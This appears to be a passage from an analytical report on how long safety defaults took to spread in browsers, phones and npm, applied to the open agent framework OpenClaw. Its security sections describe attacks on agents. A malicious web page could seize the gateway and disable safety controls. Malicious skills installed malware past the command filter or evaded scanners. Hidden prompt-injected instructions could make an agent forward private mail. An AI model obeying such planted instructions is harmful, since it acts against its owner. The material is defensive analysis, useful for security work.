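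The model also fits open frameworks poorly in one respect, because its busts happen when investment has built up too much supply, and an extra copy of OpenClaw costs nothing to make. Investment could, however, build too much computing power for the AI models that these frameworks use. If companies that sell access to AI models had to raise prices sharply after a bust, a free framework would suddenly become expensive to run.

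Roman and Bertolotti also found that booms and busts start at lower values of α and σ when a few technologies have many more links than the rest. Open frameworks likewise depend on a few model providers. OpenClaw's creator blamed one of them, Anthropic, for the fall in downloads in May, but downloads soon recovered. A fall in regular users that lasted a year or more, however, would rule out every Bass curve in this forecast.

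## How long safety practices took in earlier software

People's safety as open agent frameworks spread will depend partly on how quickly protective measures become routine. Browsers had been spreading for almost 24 years before half of the pages people loaded were encrypted. On smartphones, the practices examined here took one to seven years to become standard.

### Measuring the lag

Each practice has four dates: the product's launch, the first serious attack of the kind the practice addresses, the practice's first appearance, and the day it became the default or covered half of all use, whichever came first. The practice lag is the time from the launch to the fourth date. A practice counts as a default once a major product applies it to all new users unless they turn it off.

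The starting date for browsers is April 1993, with Mosaic. The iPhone (June 2007) and Android phones (October 2008) have separate starting dates because Apple and Google set separate rules. The test case for open-source tools is npm, the registry from which people install OpenClaw. The first version of npm came out in January 2010. That date is consistent with *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026), which describes a setting that npm changed in July 2026.

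### Encrypted web pages

Anyone on the same network can read or change a page that a browser loads over plain HTTP. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and checks a certificate, a signed file that proves which website is at the other end. According to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, Netscape introduced HTTPS in about 1994, mainly to protect payments and passwords.

The danger of sending data unencrypted was well known. In February 1994 CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to computer attacks, warned that intruders were collecting passwords from network traffic. In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people take over the accounts of others on the same open Wi-Fi. Yet in 2015, 55–70% of page loads used unencrypted HTTP.

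Website owners had to pay for encryption and set it up, while most of the benefit went to their visitors. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate and $766 for one covering all of a site's subdomains. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install a certificate and had to repeat the job every year or so. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which only 45% of certificates on web servers were correctly configured. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* also attributes the delay in adopting HTTPS to technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

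Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, opened to the public on December 3, 2015. A program on the web server requests and renews the certificates automatically. They expire after 90 days, which gives administrators a good reason to automate the job. Let's Encrypt (2017) reports that less than 40% of page loads were encrypted when the service opened. According to Threatpost, the share first passed 50% for a single day in October 2016 and on a two-week average about three months later. The lag is therefore 23.8 years.

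Free certificates explain only part of the rise. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, shows that the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome had been growing since at least July 2014, 17 months before Let's Encrypt opened. Page loads are concentrated on a few very large sites, whose owners could easily afford $178 for a certificate. Among 100 top sites outside Google, the share that sent all visitors to an encrypted version rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. Felt and colleagues attribute this to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

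Let's Encrypt and website-building services have been credited with the growth of HTTPS among smaller sites. Of roughly a million sites, 30% offered HTTPS in April 2016 and 40% in February 2017. Only 10% used it by default in February 2017, a month after half of page loads became encrypted.

Firefox and Chrome began warning people about typing passwords into unencrypted pages in early 2017, just as the encrypted share was passing 50%. The warnings therefore came too late to explain the first half of the rise, though they may well have helped afterwards. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome's page loads rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. That is a rise in log-odds of about 0.8 to 1.0 a year, close to the yearly q of 0.90 for Android in developed countries. Most of the 24 years passed before encryption began to spread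 at this rate.

Chrome took even longer to warn users by default before connecting to unencrypted sites, because warnings about most of the web would have made the browser unpleasant to use. In 2022 Google added an optional setting that asks the user before making such a connection. A later trial showed that the median user would see less than one warning a week. On October 21, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that the setting was on for everyone. It describes the older "Not Secure" label as inadequate because people overlook it and it appears only after the browser has sent their data.

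### Automatic updates and sandboxing

In September 2001 the Nimda worm infected computers partly through a flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, but many users had not installed it. Firefox began downloading its own updates in November 2005. Chrome installed updates without asking from its first release in September 2008, and Microsoft started moving Internet Explorer users to new versions automatically in January 2012.

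A sandbox runs a web page's code with limited rights, so a malicious page cannot easily reach the user's files even if it exploits a browser flaw. In June 2004 attackers planted code on legitimate websites that infected visitors who used Internet Explorer. Internet Explorer 7 ran pages with reduced rights on Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, but not on Windows XP, which far more people had. Chrome sandboxed pages for all its users from the start. Firefox finished a comparable design only in 2017, after changing how add-ons worked.

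New products made both practices standard sooner than old ones did. Chrome had no existing add-ons to break, an advantage similar to the one new GitHub projects have in adopting coding agents. Counted from Mosaic, both lags are 15.4 years, though Chrome's own users had both practices from the start. The figure also understates the lag for browsers as a group. Chrome still accounted for less than 10% of browser use in December 2010, so most people got its protections years after the date in the table below.

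### Apps on smartphones

For its first year, the iPhone could run other companies' apps only as web pages. When the App Store opened in July 2008, Apple checked each app before listing it. Google's store, then named Android Market, opened in October 2008 without such a check, and Android also let people install apps from elsewhere. In March 2011, Google removed more than 50 apps infected with DroidDream malware from its store and remotely deleted them from people's phones.

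Google tightened its checks on Android apps in stages. In February 2012 it announced Bouncer, a service that scanned apps in its store and ran them on simulated phones to look for malicious behaviour. Later that year, Android 4.2 added an optional scan of apps from other sources. In March 2015 Google announced that, for several months, staff had been helping to review apps before publication.

Early Android versions listed all the permissions an app wanted when the user installed it, and users could refuse only by not installing the app. In December 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against the maker of a popular Android flashlight app that had passed users' locations to advertisers. Android 6.0, released in October 2015, asked users for each sensitive permission when an app first needed it. But phone makers and mobile operators controlled most Android updates, so Google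 could change the software on those phones much more slowly than the rules of its own store. Two years after the release, only about half of devices had version 6.0 or later.

Apple's closed store had privacy gaps too. From 2008, iPhone apps had to ask before using a person's location, but not before reading the address book. In February 2012 a programmer found that Path, a social network whose app Apple had approved, was uploading users' entire contact lists. Apple added prompts for contacts, calendars and photos that September. Counting from each company's first phone, Apple added these prompts only about two years faster than Google.

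### Accounts, alerts and signatures in npm

Someone who takes over a maintainer's npm account can send malicious code to everyone who installs that maintainer's packages. Two-factor login makes this harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. npm (2017) introduced it on October 4, 2017, but publishers had to turn it on themselves by typing a command. In *Node.js just got better enterprise security*, Harris (2017) reports that the registry by then held more than 550,000 packages and served 8.8 million developers, and describes npm as the first software registry to offer two-factor login to publishers.

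Few npm publishers used two-factor login. In mid-2018 attackers used a stolen account to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, part of a popular tool for checking code, and *Enable 2FA* cites the incident as an example of slow uptake. GitHub, which bought npm in 2020, disclosed in May 2022 that 6.44% of npm users had two-factor login, more than four years after it became available.

GitHub made two-factor login mandatory only after another series of stolen accounts. In autumn 2021 attackers took over the popular packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc, and on November 15 GitHub announced that it would require two-factor login for popular packages (GitHub, 2021). Eleven weeks later the requirement took effect for maintainers of the 100 packages with the most dependents (GitHub, *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022), and on May 31 GitHub extended it to the top 500 (GitHub,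 *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA*, 2022). Two-factor publishing became the default for new packages in December 2025.

Two-factor login would not have prevented every takeover. GitHub's 2021 announcement also disclosed a flaw in the registry that let an attacker publish a new version of any package without authorisation. GitHub fixed it within six hours of the report and found no sign of abuse in its records, but those went back only to September 2020 and the flaw was older.

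Vulnerability alerts, which warn developers that their software depends on code with a known flaw, spread much more easily. In September 2017 the credit agency Equifax revealed that attackers had stolen data on more than 140 million people by exploiting a known flaw in an open-source library. GitHub launched alerts for JavaScript and Ruby projects that November and turned them on by default for public projects. Alerts don't break anything and take developers almost no effort, though developers can ignore them.

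Signing by authors has made the least progress. An author signs a package with a private key, and the installing computer checks the signature. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a commenter who says that Linux distributions have had this since the 1990s and that npm has rejected proposals for it for a decade. Another commenter replies that Linux distributions are safer because few people can publish and updates arrive with a delay. If attackers control the system that builds a package, it will sign their code too. The 2025 attacks on npm did go through accounts and publishing systems, which supports this objection, but a signing key kept off those systems would still have added an obstacle.

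### The Shai-Hulud worm

In early September 2025 attackers tricked the maintainer of chalk and debug into giving up an npm account. The two packages had more than a billion weekly downloads between them, according to Heglas (2026), in *Rok po Shai-Hulud*. A week later, on September 14, GitHub learned of a worm named Shai-Hulud, which spread in three steps:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and npm automatically ran a script that came with it.
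2. The script searched the developer's machine for tokens, the long passwords that let programs log in on a person's behalf.
3. If it found an npm token, the worm used it to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages, and the cycle began again.

Two-factor login did not stop the worm, because tokens made for automated publishing did not require a second factor. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* reports that GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained traces of the worm. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* counts 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions, so GitHub's figure may refer to versions.

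GitHub already had a safer method, trusted publishing, which gives an automated build a short-lived credential for one run and leaves no long-lived token to steal. The Python registry PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and npm followed on July 31, 2025. GitHub intended to let adoption grow organically, but the worm appeared six weeks after npm added trusted publishing.

The rules then changed quickly. According to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), new publishing tokens would last seven days by default instead of 30, and at most 90 days instead of indefinitely. In December GitHub began revoking the oldest type of token. In July 2026 npm 12 stopped running install scripts without the user's approval (The Hacker News, 2026). In August npm added staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release with two-factor login before anyone can install it. GitHub aims to stop tokens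 that skip two-factor login from publishing directly in January 2027, according to *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026).

The default for install scripts changed ten months after the worm, but the weakness was far older. On August 2, 2017, almost nine years before that change, npm published a notice about malware in a package called crossenv, which also ran its code through an install script.

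Attackers had adapted by the time the new default arrived. Heglas cites a Phoenix Security analysis which found that by June 2026 disabling install scripts was no longer enough. For example, a package fetched from a code repository could replace the program doing the fetching and so run its own code. On August 4 another worm, ChainDrop, spread from one maintainer's GitHub account to hundreds of packages. In October GitHub fixed a weakness in trusted publishing that had left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover by anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name (The Hacker News, *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking*, 2026). Staged and trusted publishing, the strongest protections, are still optional, according to InfoQ.

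### The lags side by side

The last column gives the years from the first serious attack to the default, or to half of use.

| Product and practice | First serious attack | First appearance | Default or half of use | Lag from launch, years | From attack, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers: encrypted pages | October 2010 | 1994 | January 2017 | 23.8 | 6.3 |
| Browsers: automatic updates | September 2001 | November 2005 | September 2008 | 15.4 | 7.0 |
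| Browsers: sandboxing | June 2004 | January 2007 | September 2008 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| iPhone: review before sale | none beforehand | July 2008 | July 2008 | 1.0 | – |
| iPhone: prompts for contacts | February 2012 | September 2012 | September 2012 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Android: scanning of the store | March 2011 | February 2012 | February 2012 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Android: review before publication | March 2011 | by March 2015 | by March 2015 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
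| Android: prompts while an app runs | December 2013 | October 2015 | October 2015 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| npm: vulnerability alerts | September 2017 | November 2017 | November 2017 | 7.8 | 0.2 |
| npm: two-factor login for publishers | mid-2018 | October 2017 | December 2025 | 15.9 | 7.4 |
| npm: approval for install scripts | August 2017 | optional for years | July 2026 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| npm: signing by authors | – | – | not yet | almost 17 so far | – |

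Every safety practice on phones became standard sooner after launch than any practice in browsers or npm. Phones came later than browsers, and their makers had seen what malware did to PCs. But npm launched after both phone platforms, and three of its four practices took more than 15 years to become standard, so a later launch does not by itself lead to faster adoption.

### Why some practices spread faster

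Central control can help a safety practice spread quickly once a company decides to require it, but it doesn't necessarily make the company decide sooner. Apple and Google control what enters their stores, while millions of site owners had to adopt HTTPS one by one. A single company also runs npm, yet npm didn't require two-factor login until 2022, although the eslint-scope attack had shown the need in 2018. The change was quick once GitHub had decided on it.

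The delays in the table fit better with how much work each practice creates for outsiders. In the four cases where the default came within two years of the attack, the platform's owner could do most of the work. Scanning a store or sending an alert requires nothing from developers in advance. Even Android's new prompts didn't require immediate changes, because older apps could keep the old install-time permissions for a while. The slow cases all required work from other people. HTTPS needed site owners to install certificates, two-factor login needed publishers to change how they released software, and blocking install scripts breaks builds that depend on them. Requiring review for every Android app meant hiring reviewers and slowing publication, which may be why it came three years after scanning.

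Price matters for the same reason, though the evidence is mixed. Let's Encrypt removed both the price of certificates and most of the labour, so we can't tell how much of its effect on small sites came from each. Large sites were already moving to HTTPS without it.

Defaults had a strong effect. Two-factor login reached 6.44% of npm users after more than four years as an option, whereas a requirement could cover the maintainers of the top packages within months. The comparison is slightly unfair because those maintainers had more reason to protect their accounts anyway. In this table, the lag also ends when a practice becomes the default, so the table cannot show how much defaults speed up adoption.

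Public incidents often determined when safety practices changed, but many incidents changed nothing. The Path incident led to new prompts in seven months, and Shai-Hulud led to new token limits within weeks. Crossenv, eslint-scope and Firesheep had much less effect on defaults at the time. The incidents that led to changes tended to affect many people at once and leave one company clearly responsible for the fix, but with so few cases, that could be coincidence.

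### Limits of the comparison

Twelve practices are too few for a statistical test, and several overlap. Two rows involve DroidDream, and two others end with Chrome's release. The practices are also well known because most of them eventually succeeded. Felt and colleagues measured a practice that failed, a scheme that let a website tell browsers which certificates to trust. In February 2017, 0.5% of about a million sites used it, and browsers later dropped it. Including such failures would lengthen the typical lag or leave it undefined.

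The dates of the first attacks are a matter of judgement. If CERT's 1994 warning counts as the first attack on web traffic, the lag between attack and encryption grows from 6 years to 23. Lags counted from launch also include years in which a practice would have protected almost nobody, because some of the threats did not exist yet. In 1993 there were hardly any online shops to attack, and nobody could have built a sandbox against techniques that attackers had not yet invented.

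A single date also hides large differences between countries. In February 2017, Chrome on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, but 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Papagiannidis, Gebka and colleagues (2015), in *Diffusion of web technologies and practices*, followed three web technologies over 13 years and found that their spread could differ by technology, region and industry.

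## Safety practices around open agents so far

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons, began scanning every upload for malware within about three months of OpenClaw's first release. Android's store took more than three years to do the same. Other protections have come more slowly. In mid-2026, OpenClaw still ran commands on its owner's computer without requiring approval, and owners had to turn on the sandbox themselves.

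| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | First release | launch |
| Early January 2026 | Sandbox support | safeguard |
| Late January | Patch for a flaw that let web pages take over the agent | safeguard |
| January 31 | Researchers file the first of 470 security advisories; 21,639 installations reachable from the internet | flaws, exposure |
| February 2–3 | VirusTotal warns about add-ons; researchers disclose the January flaw | warning |
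| February | ClawHub starts scanning all add-ons | safeguard |
| February 12 | Over 135,000 reachable installations, by a broader count | exposure |
| March | China restricts use by state bodies | warning |
| March 31 | 63,070 reachable installations, by a stricter count | exposure |
| May 28 | Release with 300 dependencies, down from 645 in February | safeguard |
| June 25 | Press reports of malicious add-ons on ClawHub | attack |
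| August 30 | Version 2.0, with stricter approvals | safeguard |
| September 21 | Report of an outside audit that found 24 flaws | flaws, safeguard |

### How attackers reach an agent

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, passes messages between chat apps, the AI model and the tools. Before the January patch, a malicious web page could obtain the gateway's access token, connect to the gateway, switch off its safety controls and run commands, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. Keeping the gateway off the internet did not help, because the owner's browser made the connection. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks. The security company Tenable lists two more flaws from the same period that let attackers insert commands.

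Attackers can also publish add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. A skill is a folder containing plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. OpenClaw loads the instructions into the model's context and treats them as trusted. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a skill that installed malware in two stages entirely through the model, bypassing the filter that checks commands. VirusTotal (2026), the Google-owned malware-scanning service, warned that an agent without a sandbox puts practically the whole computer at risk.

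Estimates of how many skills were malicious differ. Tenable reports that a bot run by the security company Koi found a few hundred. Securonix, another security company, cites estimates of 12–20% of all skills, but these include skills that are vulnerable rather than malicious. An article on longform.social says about one in twelve were malicious when ClawHub had more than 13,700 skills.

Scanning did not keep all malicious skills off ClawHub. On June 25, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that ClawHub carried two skills that steal data from Macs, apparently the same two that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had analysed. Unit 42 also found a skill that evaded both of ClawHub's scanners because it contained a file larger than their size limits. Two more skills steered the agent to make money for their creators.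 One inserted affiliate links, which pay a commission, and the other used front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's expected order.

Prompt injection doesn't require the user to install anything. An agent reads web pages and messages, and its model can treat instructions hidden in them as its owner's. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises users to distrust any action the agent proposes right after reading a page or message, unless they asked for it. This only works if the agent proposes the action before taking it.

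Installations that anyone on the internet can reach are also a risk, although many ask for a password. Securonix describes a common mistake in which people put a misconfigured web server in front of the gateway. Every connection then seemed to come from the owner's computer, so the gateway asked nobody for credentials. Reducing the number of reachable installations leaves fewer targets but doesn't make the software on the remaining ones safer.

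Securonix and O'Reilly describe OpenClaw as open to the network by default, but Censys does not. The type of installation may explain the disagreement. According to *Security*, a recent page of OpenClaw's documentation, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from its own computer, but the container images, which are ready-made packages often used on servers, accept them from outside. The default may also have changed since the winter.

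### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed all 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. About four a day arrived until February 16, more than twelve a day in the rest of February, and about five a day after that. These rates partly reflect attention, because OpenClaw was famous, had no mature process for handling reports, and attracted many researchers at once. A less famous project could have just as many flaws.

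The gateway accounted for 121 advisories, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones. Another 119 concerned the code that connects OpenClaw to chat apps. This code often identified people by details they could change, which let a stranger pose as an approved sender. The command filter accounted for 77. It judged a command by its text, but the same command can be written in many ways.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of these flaws to the choice to give each part of OpenClaw its own rules for whom to trust. As a result, an attacker could combine three flaws that researchers had rated moderate or high to take over the computer completely, and fixing one part leaves other combinations possible.

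Only 11 advisories concern the text that the model reads, but this count probably understates the risk from prompt injection. According to a May 2026 copy of OpenClaw's security guide, the maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past another barrier, such as the sandbox.

### The safeguards and their limits

When someone publishes a skill, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of its files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis, it examines the whole package. A language model then summarises what the code does, for example whether it downloads other programs or tries to push the agent into unsafe behaviour. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks malicious ones. VirusTotal rescans every active skill daily, in case a harmless one has changed.

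The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported the scanning arrangement in February. OpenClaw warned in its announcement that scanning would miss a skill that uses plain language to tell the agent to do harm. It also promised a threat model, a public security roadmap, details of a code audit and a formal process for reporting flaws. The documentation now contains a threat model and instructions for reporting flaws. In June, Unit 42 reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA would also run its own analysis tool on all skills.

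According to OpenClaw's documentation for the June version, the sandbox is optional, and tools run directly on the computer when it is off. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* dates sandbox support to version 2026.1.5 and reports that since versions 2026.3.31 and 2026.4.1 commands run in the sandbox automatically if a runtime environment is present. Probably both are right, and OpenClaw sends commands to the sandbox automatically only once the owner has set one up.

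Even a working sandbox has limits. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the strength of OpenClaw's sandbox depended entirely on how the owner had configured the underlying container software, because OpenClaw itself never enforced the isolation. A sandboxed agent can also misuse whatever the owner lets it reach. If it can read and send mail, for example, a hidden instruction can make it forward a private message.

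In version 2.0, an approval now applies only to the exact request, command, session and person that received it, so an attacker cannot reuse it for something else, according to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*. Passwords and keys can reach the services that need them without appearing in text that the model reads. The software also asks for confirmation before installing plugins from arbitrary sources, according to the same notes.

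In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarised an audit that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out as part of an OpenAI programme. The auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high-severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenClaw has fixed all those that it could act on. The absence of critical flaws is encouraging, but the total from a single audit is not comparable with the total from many public reports. One recurring problem was that permissions did not carry over correctly when a request passed through several steps. Suwansathit and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the spring, so the patches since then had probably not removed the underlying design problem.

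### What the maintainers told GitHub

In a video interview published by GitHub, Steinberger and several other maintainers described their first six months. They had to deal with thousands of issues and pull requests, some from the automated contributors described earlier. One company used an automated pull request to advertise its product. Steinberger calls these contributions "prompt requests" because an agent has often written the code.

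Copied pull requests weakened an old safeguard. Open-source maintainers usually trust people who have already contributed good work, and OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes the project had accepted. People were collecting these badges by copying others' pull requests. This was a security problem even when the copied code was fine, because a trusted contributor can more easily slip in harmful code.

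The maintainers now look for evidence that a contributor understands the change, such as test results, screenshots or a transcript of the conversation with the agent. They also use AI tools to review code. They remained open to newcomers because many of the first-time contributions they accepted came from non-developers with a specific problem to solve.

Attacks on other open-source projects, such as those on npm, led OpenClaw's maintainers to look closely at its dependencies, the outside packages it needs to run. They reduced the number in the core program and contacted the maintainers of the rest. By OpenClaw's count, installed packages fell from 645 in the February 26 release to 300 in the May 28 release. Part of the drop came from moving features such as the WhatsApp and Slack connections into separate plugins, so owners who install those plugins get some of the packages back.

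### Convenience and safe defaults

Users complained when OpenClaw's maintainers restricted which files the agent could reach, but fewer restrictions could lead to security incidents. Steinberger told GitHub that it was hard to make the agent both convenient and safe enough by default.

OpenClaw's security guide defends running commands without approval as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. The owner could run the same commands by hand, so an approval prompt adds little protection if the request really comes from the owner. But the agent also acts on text from strangers, and then a prompt may be the owner's only chance to notice that something is wrong.

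The guide offers a stricter set-up that an owner can copy in about a minute. It limits the agent to messaging tools and blocks commands, automation and most file access, and the owner can then restore individual tools. This is much safer, but few owners are likely to keep it because it removes many of the reasons people install OpenClaw. By contrast, Rudolph reports that in version 2.0 the project moved much of the configuration out of the initial set-up so that people could start a conversation sooner. Newcomers now see fewer settings before they begin, so the defaults matter more.

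Rival products have made different choices. Nous Research's documentation for Hermes Agent describes approval prompts for dangerous commands and a "YOLO mode" that turns them off for one session. While it is on, Hermes shows a red banner at the start of the session and a warning in the status bar. Hermes gained stars quickly in 2026, so the approval prompts do not seem to have put off many people. Claude Code users have to enable its sandbox themselves. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic.

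A serious argument against relying on confirmation prompts is that people get used to approving them. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without confirmation more often than new users. Prompts that appear only for unusual or destructive actions should hold people's attention better, but the software then has to recognise those actions, which OpenClaw's command filter often failed to do.

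### Shared rules and official guidance

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. Its June 2025 specification calls for the program running the agent to get the user's consent before using a tool, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce these measures, so a developer can connect an agent through MCP, skip the prompts and still have a working product.

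OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, released a list of the top ten risks for agents in December 2025. It includes hijacking an agent's goals, misuse of tools, abuse of the agent's identity or privileges, and attacks through add-ons and other components. OWASP's lists are not binding, but programs can check for the risks on them. According to the UNU Campus Computing Centre, the security company Adversa AI built SecureClaw, which tests an OpenClaw installation against all ten. The owner still has to know about SecureClaw and install it.

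NIST, the American standards agency, has had a voluntary framework for managing AI risks since 2023, but it predates OpenClaw and contains little about agents. In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agent systems, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. Singapore also published voluntary guidance in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can access and making particular people accountable for what it does.

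In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict state agencies and state-owned companies from running OpenClaw over security concerns, according to the UNU Campus Computing Centre. In the same week Tencent announced products built on OpenClaw, and local governments in Shenzhen and elsewhere drafted measures to support businesses that use it. The restriction protects sensitive offices but does little to protect the individuals and small firms that the other measures encourage to use OpenClaw.

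### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs and ensure that people can oversee and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment postponed the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

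The Act classifies systems by use, so OpenClaw is not high-risk merely because it can run commands. Someone who uses it at home to sort mail has no duties as a user under the Act. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, except in high-risk and a few other uses. But a company that set up OpenClaw to rank job applicants would turn a general tool into a high-risk system and could take on the maker's duties. The Act will apply to some companies that use open agents, but to hardly any of the individuals who have driven OpenClaw's spread.

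### Which practices are on by default

The table covers OpenClaw unless it names another source of the rule.

| Practice | Status | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer | on by default | container images are open to the network |
| Strangers who message the agent get a pairing code, and it ignores their message | on by default | most chat channels, not all |
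| Only approved groups can use the agent | on by default | a few workspace channels trust every member |
| Malware scan of skills on ClawHub | on by default | suspicious skills remain available |
| Confirmation before installing plugins from arbitrary sources | on by default | since August 2026 |
| Sandbox for tools | optional | strength depends on configuration |
| Approval before running commands | optional | on by default in Hermes Agent for dangerous commands |
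| Security audit command and stricter set-up | optional | the automatic fixes cover only some settings |
| Outside tools such as SecureClaw | optional | owner must install them |
| Consent before each tool call, under MCP | recommended | the protocol cannot enforce it |
| American standards for agents | proposed | NIST began work in early 2026 |
| Oversight and logs for high-risk uses in the EU | law, not yet in force | from December 2027 |

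The defaults mostly control who can talk to the agent, while the optional practices limit what it can do once someone has misled it. For example, a pairing code stops a stranger from talking to the agent on WhatsApp, but it doesn't protect against a harmful instruction in a web page the owner asked the agent to read.

### How many people use the protections

No published figures seem to exist for how many OpenClaw owners use the sandbox, require approvals or run the audit command. The audit results could supply some of these figures, since OpenClaw's documentation gives each finding a fixed code, but they stay on the owner's computer. The best available sign of caution is the possible fall in reachable installations during March, which could also be due to people who stopped using the program.

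Surveys of companies provide some evidence about human review of agents' work, though not about OpenClaw in particular. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share who said they already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards it within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

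The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations that deploy agents, so the 56% represents about 66 people. Of those 118, 32% already allowed such changes in specific low-risk cases, and 24% were working towards it. If the July group was about as large and both were random samples, chance would be unlikely to produce a 19-point fall. But the respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month.

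The mix of respondents also changed. People with the final say on buying AI made up 53% of the August group and 44% of the July group. Plumb notes that the figure also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%. Comparing only these buyers removes one difference between the groups, but others may remain, and the August group included only about 60 such buyers.

Other answers suggest that the two groups differed in more than their job titles. The share using OpenAI's tools for testing agents rose from 31% to 59% in a month, much faster than companies usually change their tools. The share expecting their reliability spending to grow most in human review was almost unchanged, at 31% in July and 30% in August. That share would probably have risen if firms had really turned back towards human approval.

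Two surveys taken a month apart with different volunteers cannot establish a trend. In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents and AI features before release said at least one that passed the tests had caused a failure that customers noticed within the past year. That is a good reason for companies to keep a person involved, whether or not more of them are now doing so.

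## How much time adoption speed leaves for safety practices

OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August 2026 with a new sandbox for untrusted code, but the sandbox was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). How much it matters when a safety practice is slow to become the default depends on how many people adopt open frameworks in the meantime, which the Bass model can estimate. If a practice becomes the default L years after launch, F(L) is the share of all eventual adopters who started without that default.

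### Adopters before the default

F(L) counts people, but not how long they went without protection. Total exposure adds up the time that all users spend before the practice arrives, so someone who adopts two years before the default contributes two user-years. It is the area under the adoption curve up to L. Integrating the Bass formula gives

exposure = m × (L − (1/q) × ln[(1 + q/p) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)L))])

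The table applies both measures to two curves from the forecast, with a ceiling of 20 million users. Exposure is in millions of user-years.

| Years from launch to default (L) | Adopters before it, average rates | Exposure, average rates | Adopters before it, Android's rates | Exposure, Android's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | under 1% | 0.02 | under 1% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.3 | 4% | 0.3 |
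| 2 | 9% | 1.5 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 15% | 3.8 | 28% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 33% | 13.3 | 73% | 26.1 |
| 7 | 55% | 30.9 | 94% | 60.5 |
| 15 | 97% | 164 | almost 100% | 219 |

On either curve, a short delay in introducing safety practices would affect few adopters. ClawHub began scanning add-ons about three months after OpenClaw's launch, when fewer than 1% of eventual adopters would have joined. The curves are still almost identical after a year, because they have similar values of p and imitation has had little time to affect adoption.

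The two adoption curves diverge between the second and seventh years. Shortening a safety practice's delay from five years to two avoids about 12 million user-years without the practice at the average rates, and 24 million at Android's. With a seven-year delay, like the one before Android asked for permissions while an app ran, almost everyone on the faster curve would adopt before the practice arrived. After 15 years, roughly the time npm needed for two-factor login, nearly everyone on both curves has adopted.

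Open frameworks could also spread faster than Android did. The forecast included a scenario with a q of 2 a year and 200,000 regular users in April 2026. In that case 19% of eventual adopters would have joined after two years, 63% after three and 99% after five.

With a ceiling of 100 million, the user-years would be five times as large. Exposure also gives every user-year equal weight, though an agent that reads a calendar is less dangerous than one that can run any command. Later user-years are probably riskier than early ones, because criminals have more to gain from attacking a popular program.

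### Why time may be short

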